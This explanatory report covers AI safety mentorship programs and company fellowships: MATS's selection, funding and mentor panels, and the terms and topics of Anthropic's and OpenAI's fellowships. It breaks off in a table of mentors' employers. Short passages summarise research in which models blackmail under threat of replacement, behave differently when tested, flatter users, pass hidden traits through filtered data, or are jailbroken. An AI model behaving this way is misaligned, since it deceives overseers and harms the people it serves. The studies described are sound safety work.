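# How mentorship programs and fellowships train newcomers for AI companies' alignment and interpretability teams

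## What the programs are and how newcomers move through them

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people now enter the field through mentorship programs, which are short placements where a newcomer carries out a research project under an experienced researcher, often with a stipend. The largest is MATS, an independent nonprofit program in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since set up their own fellowships.

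The programs have grown with the field. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The guide also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers to the field, that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026. If both figures are roughly right, the number of fellows training in 2026 will be comparable to the field's entire full-time workforce in 2025.

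### The main terms

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some of it studies sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they already believe. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features a 2023 paper on sycophancy by Mrinank Sharma, the MATS fellow Meg Tong and colleagues, who found the behavior in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found, in existing records of which answers people prefer, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Developers train models on such preferences, so the training probably explains part of the problem.

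Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify which internal parts produce a behavior. A language model contains many numerical units called neurons, and no programmer decides what each one does. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which MATS lists as a paper from its winter 2022-23 cohort, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect whether the input text had a given property, using only the model's internal activity. By limiting a classifier to one neuron, they could find individual neurons that tracked a single property.

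Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Jesse Hoogland, a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022-23, later founded Timaeus, a research organization. Its research agenda (the connected questions and methods that a team or researcher pursues over years) is developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings form during training.

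Research taste is judgment about which questions are worth working on and which approaches are likely to succeed. If a model does something alarming in a test, one researcher might spend a month tracing the computation inside it. Another might start by reading the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, then change a line to see whether the action changes too. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tells applicants on his MATS page that he favors whichever tool suits the problem, including simple ones. It takes taste to choose that tool before the results are in. Some mentors treat taste as the main thing to teach. MATS staff wrote that certain mentors in their summer 2023 cohort put little weight on finished research and encouraged fellows to change direction often to develop better taste.

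### From a first course to a job

Newcomers often start with an introductory course. The early 2023 version of one widely used curriculum, compiled by the researcher Richard Ngo, had eight weeks of readings and a final project, and did not teach programming. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with a staff of seven, runs courses on AI safety and, according to 80,000 Hours, has reached more than 7,000 people.

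Next, newcomers get practice through bootcamps and part-time projects. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering for people who want technical alignment jobs. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time programs in which participants join a supervised project alongside a job or a degree. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, studied AI hardware under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Not everyone takes all these steps, and MATS accepts applicants with no earlier experience in AI safety.

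The application to MATS is long. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked for two written answers of up to 600 words each, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work, which includes most interpretability, then took standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours of coding for those who reached that test. Those who passed applied to streams, which are sets of places belonging to one mentor or a group of mentors, who pick their own fellows. Mentors often interview applicants or give them further tests before ranking them. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS makes offers based on both rankings. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Company fellowships also match people with mentors, but at Anthropic those mentors are the company's own researchers.

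How a fellow gets a project depends on the mentor. Some mentors assign a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it, while others offer a short list or let the fellow propose something. According to MATS, Anthropic holds a pitch session in the first week of the autumn 2026 stream led by its researchers. Fellows hear the proposals, may pitch their own ideas, and spend about a week trying projects before stating their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project is its main supervisor and makes the decisions at key milestones.

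The research takes ten to twelve weeks, full time. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning and with problems that have stalled the work. In its call for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS (2025) set two milestones. Partway through, fellows write a research plan describing a risk, how their project could reduce it, and the remaining work. At the end, they present a poster at a symposium for researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area. Many projects also become papers.

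One project from that summer, listed by MATS (2025), gives an idea of the scale. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes the test less informative. Andrew Qin and Tim Hua, with Nanda as their mentor, built two models with this flaw and altered the models' internal activity during testing so that they acted more as they would in ordinary use. Nanda's description of his stream for the following summer lists the same problem as a possible topic for fellows. The topic may have been his from the start, or he may have added it because of the fellows' results.

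After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS has accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts. For summer 2025, it based its decisions largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan.

Fellows then move on to a job, a doctorate or a new organization. Nina Panickssery spent summer 2023 at MATS under Evan Hubinger, published a paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity, and joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Panickssery has since mentored SPAR and MATS fellows. Johannes Treutlein, another of Hubinger's fellows, started a PhD after the summer of 2022 and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Hubinger also mentored, now heads Apollo Research, an alignment organization in London. MATS chose these stories for a recruitment page, so they are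 weak evidence of how common these routes are.

### How the programs grew

MATS began as a part-time project of Stanford students. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. The organizers found participants by asking discussion leaders on an introductory course for recommendations. The only mentor was Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic. Participants read through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a post explaining and extending an earlier piece of research that Hubinger had selected. The organizers planned for about 10 to 15 posts, which suggests a similar number of participants. Hubinger then judged the posts to decide who would continue to two months of original research on problems from Hubinger's list.

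MATS held its first full-scale program in summer 2022, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The following winter it had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and in summer 2023 it took 60 fellows from 461 applicants, with 15 mentors. By summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. For summer 2026 it announced its largest cohort up to then, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Those figures were planned, but *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, also puts the number of offers at about 120.

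Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of fellows roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold. A cohort now draws on many more researchers' ideas than it did at the start, at least if those researchers differ from one another. Mentors often supervise projects together, so the growth doesn't mean that each fellow has their own mentor.

MATS used to run two cohorts a year, and in 2026 it added its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three. MATS lists that cohort's dates, subjects and mentors, but not the number of fellows. The cohort finished on December 4. Over its whole history, MATS counts 631 participants.

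The companies started their own programs later. In late 2024 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program, a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work with its staff on safety research for six months, starting in March 2025. Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the preceding year, so the fellowship formalized an existing practice. OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, on April 6, 2026. It is open to researchers from outside the company, and the first round runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

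### Who pays

MATS is expensive to run. In the cohort that starts in January 2027, it will pay fellows $6,400 a month and cover their housing, meals and travel. Fellows working on technical subjects will also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. About $20.0 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until recently, and Good Ventures, a closely connected foundation. Most of the money behind both comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The next largest donors were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ($450,000), a nonprofit that once handled MATS's finances, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000). The investor Jaan Tallinn finances that fund, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers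 in the field.

Coefficient Giving also funds earlier steps on the route. As Open Philanthropy, it helped pay for the 2021 trial at Stanford, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA in January 2025. Its staff now also serve as mentors, leading a stream described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A funder this large can affect what a program teaches without giving instructions. Discussing the summer 2023 cohort, MATS staff acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped their choice of mentors, though they said they largely shared those priorities and were looking for other donors.

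AI companies provide very little of the funding in MATS's accounts. From 2024 to early 2026, their listed gifts were computing credits and product access worth an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic, $100,000 from Google and $120,000 from OpenAI, plus research grants of unstated value from Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. The companies mainly contribute their researchers' time, whose value doesn't appear in any donation list. For their own fellowships, however, Anthropic supplies both the money and the mentors, and OpenAI funds the outside researchers it selects, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reported.

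Philanthropic and company money may become harder to tell apart. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026. That would make it one of the largest funders in the field.

### Three questions about the programs

MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the employers of its alumni, but it doesn't list the share of alumni at each, and some of them might have reached the same teams without the program. To tell whether the programs supply the companies' safety teams, we would need counts of where fellows go and some idea of what they would otherwise have done.

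AI companies provide very little of MATS's budget, but they can influence what newcomers study in other ways. Their researchers propose projects and choose fellows, and a fellow who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to pick a topic that interests its researchers. Evidence about the companies' influence therefore has to cover mentors, projects and hiring as well as funding.

These programs may make researchers' judgment more alike. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, a number equal to nearly a tenth of all participants. If fellows adopt their mentors' sense of what matters, a few people could influence what much of the field considers important. But people also apply to mentors whose views they already share, so fellows who agree with their mentor at the end of a program may have agreed at the start.

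## What the AI companies' own fellowships offer and which topics they list

A company that runs its own fellowship chooses the mentors and decides which subjects they will supervise, whereas at MATS an independent nonprofit chooses the mentors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published fellowship terms therefore give some direct evidence of who sets a newcomer's topic.

### Anthropic's terms

The Anthropic Fellows Program has become shorter and better paid since its pilot. In March 2025, Anthropic offered the first fellows six months at $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs. In a later round that year, it offered about two months, extendable by four more. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it offered four months at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 per fellow per month for computing. Over four months, that is roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000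 for computing per fellow. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

Fellows are not Anthropic employees. They work full time from shared workspaces in Berkeley or London, or remotely within the US, the UK or Canada. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace, also handled applications for the 2026 safety cohorts. Applicants went through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. They need to be fluent in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

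Anthropic expects each fellow to produce something public, usually a paper. In the pilot, it wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. When recruiting for May and July 2026, it reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. It attributed that figure to one earlier cohort in later postings, and it reports on its current program page that over 65% of fellows have published work. These figures don't contradict each other, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and some papers never appear, but 80% is probably too high as an average for the whole program.

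The terms also limit the tools that fellows can use. In the pilot, all projects had to rely on open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer send requests to a company's model. Under the 2026 terms, which are a little looser, fellows "primarily" use outside infrastructure. Someone using Claude's public API can read its answers but can't inspect its internal activity or its training data, so a fellow who wants to look inside a model will usually need an open one. An advantage of using public tools is that researchers elsewhere can repeat much of the work.

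### Who chooses the project

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. The work has to fit the company's research priorities. For May and July 2026, Anthropic named 15 potential mentors, including Jan Leike, Ethan Perez, Samuel Marks and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Nine of the 15 were also among the 14 it had named for the pilot.

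Many of the research directions were under way before the first fellows arrived. In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic gave 18 earlier pieces of work as examples of its research areas, and marked half of them as collaborations between its mentors and outside researchers.

Fellows can choose their projects, but mostly from ideas that Anthropic's researchers want to pursue. It is hard to tell from a topic list whether those ideas change what fellows work on. One person may have wanted to study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) for years and apply because Anthropic lists the subject. Another may arrive with a different plan and switch to jailbreaks after hearing a good pitch. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know what applicants planned to study before they saw the list.

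Anthropic's description of a good candidate for its 2026 safety cohorts also includes being "interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so fellows and mentors probably agree on some things before the program starts.

### Which areas Anthropic lists

Anthropic has listed the same five safety areas since 2024:

- Scalable oversight is research on keeping models helpful and honest when they become more capable than the people checking them. One approach is to have models debate each other, so that a judge can find the truth more easily.
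- Adversarial robustness and AI control cover ways of keeping a system safe in unfamiliar situations or when someone is trying to make it misbehave.
- Model organisms are models or controlled setups that researchers create to demonstrate a possible failure, much as biologists use mice to study a disease.
- Interpretability includes the mechanistic branch.
- AI welfare, or model welfare, concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what to do if they might.

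The larger changes are outside this list.

| Area or track | Pilot, March 2025 | May and July 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Adversarial robustness and AI control | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Model organisms | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Interpretability | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| AI welfare | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| AI security | Not listed | Separate posting | Separate track |
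| Machine-learning systems | Not listed | Not listed | Separate track |
| Reinforcement learning | Not listed | Not listed | Separate track |
| Economics and policy | Not listed | Not listed | Separate track |

Anthropic introduced the security track first, advertising a separate fellowship for May and July 2026 on using AI to defend code and infrastructure, with Carlini and four others as potential mentors. The remaining tracks were in place by the time Anthropic recruited for the cohort due to start in late September 2026. The University of Southern California's engineering school listed all five tracks for January 2027 in a notice to its students (USC Viterbi, 2026).

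Anthropic has dropped very little from its list of fellowship topics. Its 2024 examples of what fellows might study included dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm. Later lists omit that phrase, but fellows have still done such work, including a project on theft from blockchain programs.

### Whether the new tracks are safety work

Much of the work in the new tracks isn't specifically about safety. One track covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks for scores and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. In its posting for that track, Anthropic suggests building training environments for safety-related tasks, making tools for examining training data, and researching how models generalize. It also suggests building environments that improve Claude's abilities in the fellow's own field, so a fellow could spend all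 four months making Claude more capable.

The systems track is mostly engineering. The January 2027 posting, which the job board WFH.team reproduces as *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, suggests simulating the workloads of AI chips on ordinary processors and making an open-source project run on more kinds of chip. It also suggests building computing infrastructure for other fellows, which could help safety research indirectly.

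According to Anthropic's reinforcement learning posting, Constellation supports fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". The company also planned to give the two groups separate applications in future rounds. The program's stated purpose has changed too. For the May and July 2026 safety cohorts, it was to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. In the newer posting, it is to foster "AI research and engineering talent", and candidates no longer need to be excited about moving into safety research in particular.

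The new tracks also draw mentors from a different part of the company. None of the seven potential mentors for reinforcement learning appears on Anthropic's lists of safety mentors from 2024 or early 2026. The postings don't give the number of places in each track, so it is unclear whether safety fellows now get fewer places or the program grew. Either way, an Anthropic fellow hasn't necessarily done alignment research, so a count of the fellows the company later hires may include people who worked on other topics.

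Anthropic also offers two fellowships outside the five tracks. One is for scientists and engineers, and the other, on "conceptual reasoning", is for people in fields such as philosophy, economics and law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, both run from January 12 to May 8, 2027 and pay between $100,000 and $167,000. Fellows will look for problems that Claude handles less well than experts do, then build tests and other resources to improve it.

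More than 20 people took part in the science fellowship's pilot in summer 2026. Anthropic gave them places in its San Francisco office and access to internal evaluation tools, which the ordinary terms for safety fellows don't include. Business Today reported that, according to Anthropic, the pilot's datasets and tests now inform how the company trains Claude. The higher pay in 2027 may partly reflect experience. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that science fellows need a doctorate and several years of further work.

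Fellows in conceptual reasoning will study questions that have no single checkable answer. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to judge whether a very capable model has behaved well, so the work is relevant to alignment, though its stated aim is to make Claude reason better about hard problems in these fields.

### What Anthropic's safety fellows have worked on

Anthropic describes several past projects on its program page and in its job postings. These illustrate how fellows' work relates to the areas on the list, but Anthropic chose them to attract applicants, so they probably show the program at its best.

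Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied what they called subliminal learning, with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

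Anthropic presents this project as model-organisms research, since the fellows created a model with a known trait and watched what happened to it. The result matters in practice because a new model trained on an older model's text could acquire a flaw that nobody can see in the text. Developers can reduce this risk by using text from a model with a different base model than the new one.

Another model-organisms project studied agentic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately causes harm while acting on its own. Fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. In some scenarios, a model was about to be replaced or its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from several developers then took harmful actions, including blackmail. Because these were stress tests, the results are evidence that models can behave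 this way under pressure, but they give little indication of how often models do so in ordinary use. The project fits Anthropic's description of this research area as controlled demonstrations that prepare for future risks.

The project on rapid response to jailbreaks matched Anthropic's priorities very closely, since it helped protect a product the company sells. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding new ways around the refusals. An Anthropic fellow developed a method that can block a whole class of attacks after only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes the work as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections for its more capable models.

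Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, tested whether AI agents could attack smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. Their agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic concluded that profitable attacks by autonomous AI were technically feasible, a finding that can help defenders prepare.

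Anthropic cites the smart-contract project in its 2026 safety posting and again in its posting for machine-learning systems, as an example of engineering-heavy work. Peng is also a potential mentor in the systems track. A track's name is therefore at best a rough guide to what a fellow will do, and someone classifying the work would need to look at the projects.

All four projects fit subjects that Anthropic lists, as expected when its own researchers mentor the work. But those subjects allow quite different research. The jailbreak method went into Anthropic's safeguards, and the subliminal learning research found a problem with a way of training models. Interpretability fellows released open-source tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

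### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's fellowship has similar terms. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business publication Exame. Anthropic advertised the same amounts for its 2026 cohorts. OpenAI's fellows can also work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely, and the program lasts a little under five months.

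OpenAI said its priority areas included safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could cause severe harm. It invited applicants from computer science, cybersecurity, social science, privacy research and human-computer interaction. By the end of the fellowship, each fellow should have produced a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

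Anthropic's list of safety areas doesn't include ethics or privacy, and OpenAI's doesn't include interpretability, model organisms or AI welfare. OpenAI's researchers may still supervise research on those subjects. OpenAI staff also lead a stream at MATS, and its description, *OpenAI Safety Team*, includes interpretability, scalable oversight and AI control.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether fellows or mentors propose the projects, which is clearer at Anthropic. It describes the fellowship as support for independent research, and fellows work closely with mentors from the company. Mentors have some influence through selection, since Exame reported that applicants who advanced would have interviews with them as well as technical tests. In OpenAI's MATS stream, most fellows work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research, and the fellowship may operate in a similar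 way.

OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public interface but no access to its internal systems. They can test released models for weaknesses or build tools for supervising agents, but they can't inspect unreleased models or check how the company trains and monitors its models. OpenAI also makes no commitment in the announcement about what it will do with the results.

OpenAI said it would notify successful applicants by July 25, 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the names, number or projects of its first fellows. The first round ends in February 2027, so later that year there may be papers to compare with those from Anthropic's fellows.

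### Criticism of OpenAI's launch

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

OpenAI set up the superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike, who now mentors fellows at Anthropic, wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the AGI-readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it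 disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months.

The timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article, because a company would normally need more than a few hours to arrange a workspace, an application form and a schedule. A more serious concern is that outside fellows may not be able to do the work of an internal team. Without internal access, they can't examine an unreleased model or take part in the decision to release it. The Next Web similarly criticized OpenAI for using the fellowship to send safety questions to outsiders instead of rebuilding what it had internally.

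OpenAI still has safety researchers. The description of its MATS stream names 18 employees as tentative mentors, including members of an alignment team and a safety systems team, so the fellowship adds to existing internal work. But the number of mentors doesn't show how much computing power those teams have or how much influence they have over releases, both of which were central to the complaints about the superalignment team.

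OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its report. The investigation did include one response from the company, to the journalists' request to interview staff who study existential safety (how to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster). A spokesperson questioned the term and said it was "not, like, a thing."

### Residencies

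Some companies have also run residencies, which train people from other fields in AI research generally. An early one, the Google Brain Residency, began in 2016 and later became the Google AI Residency. Participants spent about a year doing research alongside Google's scientists. The residency has since ended, but newcomers can still work with Google DeepMind researchers such as Nanda through MATS.

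The OpenAI Residency lasts six months and takes people from fields such as mathematics, physics, neuroscience and software engineering. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists the pay as $210,000 and applications for the 2026 cohort as closed. The residency prepares people for AI research in general, so it doesn't necessarily lead to alignment work. But residents work alongside OpenAI's research teams, so they probably see more of how the company does research than its safety fellows do.

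## How MATS chooses mentors and which research areas get places

MATS builds each stream around a mentor's research agenda, so it decides much of what fellows can study when it chooses mentors, before any newcomer applies. Some mentors then give fellows little choice of project. In MATS's description of its experimental streams, one mentor at Google DeepMind offers a list of projects and tells fellows not to expect to work on their own idea.

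### From the directors' choice to a panel

At first, MATS's leaders chose the mentors themselves. Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* about picking the mentors for the second cohort. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, the program's executives were still reviewing the mentor applications for that winter. They asked how much a person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could lead to a new approach if the field needed one. They also considered the applicant's experience, what the applicant would do without MATS, and how supporting the applicant would affect the rest of the field.

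The last consideration mattered because MATS was large relative to the field. It had about 60 fellows that winter, and Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. If MATS backed too many mentors with one style of research, it could unintentionally steer the field. In that cohort, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues planned to make interpretability less dominant, support mentors in AI governance (research on laws, policies and institutions for AI), and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

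### How ratings became places

MATS described the new process in its account of the winter 2024-25 round. Prospective mentors described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they could take. MATS expected to take about 80 fellows, but the 87 prospective mentors who applied asked for a total of 223.

To judge mentor applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. The advisors worked at safety nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies. Most concentrated on applicants in their own area. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors, and everyone except one late applicant got at least three.

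Advisors could score each applicant from 1 to 10, say how confident they were, and declare any conflict of interest. They could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and add notes. MATS relied mainly on the average score and generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its panel had biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' scores.

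MATS then used the advisors' scores and recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor would get. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from fellows and research managers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered, so MATS gave places to others and brought in people from a waiting list. It also accepted one person who came forward after the list should have been final, because that person was very prominent in the field. The final cohort had 77 fellows.

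Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among advisors. If four advisors all give an applicant a 7, that applicant gets in. An applicant with two 10s and two 3s averages 6.5 and depends on MATS's discretion, even though half the advisors think the work is outstanding. Advisors probably disagree more often about unusual research agendas, so the discretionary picks matter a lot for variety. MATS doesn't say how many of these picks it made.

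### Who the advisors were

Most of the 12 advisors named more than one field. Six worked on interpretability, six on AI control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations, five on governance or security, and three on scalable oversight. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

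MATS at first kept its advisors' names private, comparing this to anonymous peer review. A reader replied that outsiders couldn't judge the process from totals by field and employer alone, and MATS later named the ten advisors who didn't object to being named. They included Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Kidd listed all five among MATS's mentors around New Year 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS ignored any scores that advisors gave themselves, but established mentors still had a large say in who would join them.

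Coefficient Giving, the main funder, indirectly influenced the panel. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had tried to understand how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions, and had built the panel from experts the funder consulted or would consult. Haimes said this sounded as if MATS chose mentors according to what would get funded. Kidd disagreed, saying that in the early days Coefficient Giving's grant managers had discussed with MATS which research to support, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had made these decisions without consulting them.

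I find both accounts plausible.

A funder has little reason to intervene if the panel already consists of people it would have asked. According to Rocket and colleagues, the number of fellows MATS could support also depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about a cohort's mentors.

Five more advisors joined the panel for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors and about half were accepted. By New Year 2026, Kidd put the panel's size at 20 to 40 people.

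### Which areas got places

MATS sorted the winter 2024-25 applicants, mentors and fellows into five areas, listing fellows under their mentor's area. One of the areas, "Agency", covers theories of how ideal agents behave and cooperate, including agent foundations.

| Area | Applicants to mentor | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
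| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants but the lowest acceptance rate. MATS accepted 7 of 24, or 29%, compared with 61% in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations. The accepted interpretability mentors averaged about 2.6 fellows each, while governance mentors averaged 1.3. That is why interpretability ranked third in number of mentors but second in number of fellows.

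The 38 mentors had about two fellows each on average, but larger streams contain more of the fellows, so the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one other in summer 2024. In winter 2023-24, Nanda alone took 10 of the 63 fellows.

### How the mix has changed

Interpretability's share of MATS research fell sharply after winter 2023-24. In that cohort, it featured in 52% of presentations and made up 44% of the research when counted by fellow. MATS planned to reduce the 44% to 35% in summer 2024, and by the following winter 23% of fellows had an interpretability mentor. The 44% and 23% figures measure nearly the same thing, so the drop is probably real.

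Around New Year 2026, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution rough shares for the current program: 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. He was probably counting mentors, not fellows, because the interviewer had asked about mentors.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of what different streams look for in applicants, groups 34 experimental streams for summer 2026 by subject. Eight were on interpretability, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluation, 13 on control and oversight, two on security and one on something else. These add up to 35 because one stream, Team Shard, counts under both interpretability and control. The analysis leaves out three streams that had dropped out and Nanda's stream, which selects fellows separately. The evaluation group includes three borderline streams, without which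 it would have eight, the same as interpretability.

These figures suggest that evaluation and control research grew relative to interpretability, but they mix counts of presentations, fellows, mentors and streams, so they don't measure a trend. The subjects also overlap. Three of the 11 mentors on MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for the company's stream, list interpretability as an interest, and all three also list AI control and monitoring.

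Governance has remained a small part of MATS, and Kidd said its share had changed by only a few percentage points in two years. Kidd said this was because other fellowships already specialize in governance and because the selection committee, which includes many governance researchers, has tended to rate governance applicants relatively low. Kidd thought good governance research might be harder to do because it is less obvious which work would lead to action.

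### The tracks added in 2026

MATS used to group its streams by subject, such as interpretability, but its newer tracks group them more by the kind of work and the kind of person who does it. The Empirical track includes interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations, so applicants can no longer tell from the tracks alone how many places each subject gets.

In autumn 2026, MATS ran two new tracks, one on biosecurity and one on founding and field-building. Biosecurity fellows work on dangers from engineered diseases, including those that AI might make easier to create. Fellows in one stream study how to stockpile protective equipment and build shelters quickly. Fellows in another use mathematical models to compare the value of early detection, medical treatments and other defenses.

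The founding track is for people who want to start or run organizations. MATS argues that AI safety has more promising ideas than people able to manage them, and that funding is growing faster than organizations can use it. Fellows may have a lot of freedom in this track. For example, mentors at Halcyon, which backs new organizations, let fellows who want to build one choose the direction. But MATS also points applicants to existing lists of ideas, including Coefficient Giving's request for research proposals, so some new organizations may pursue questions the main funder already wants answered.

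The two tracks do not necessarily take places from alignment or interpretability, because MATS was adding a third yearly cohort at the same time. It is impossible to tell without the number of fellows in each track.

### Where the mentors work

On November 16, 2026, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* listed 62 different streams for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The Empirical track had 37 of them. Many streams appeared under more than one track, including seven of the nine biosecurity streams.

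The table below counts each stream once, under its lead mentor's main employer. The employers come from stream titles, MATS's mentor biographies and Kidd's interview, except for Nanda, who is known to work at Google DeepMind. Streams are counted as unidentified if the lead mentor's main employer is still unclear.

| Employer | Streams | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 3 | Anthropic; Google DeepMind (Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna) |
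| Nonprofits and other independent research or policy groups | 19 | AI Futures Project, AI Village, Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research (2), AVERI, BlueDot Impact, Eleos (2), FAI, LawZero, Lightcone, METR, Redwood Research, Safe AI Forum, SecureBio, Simplex, SL5 Task Force, Transluce |
| Government | 2 | UK AI Security Institute (2) |
| Universities | 1 | Oxford (Oliver Crook) |
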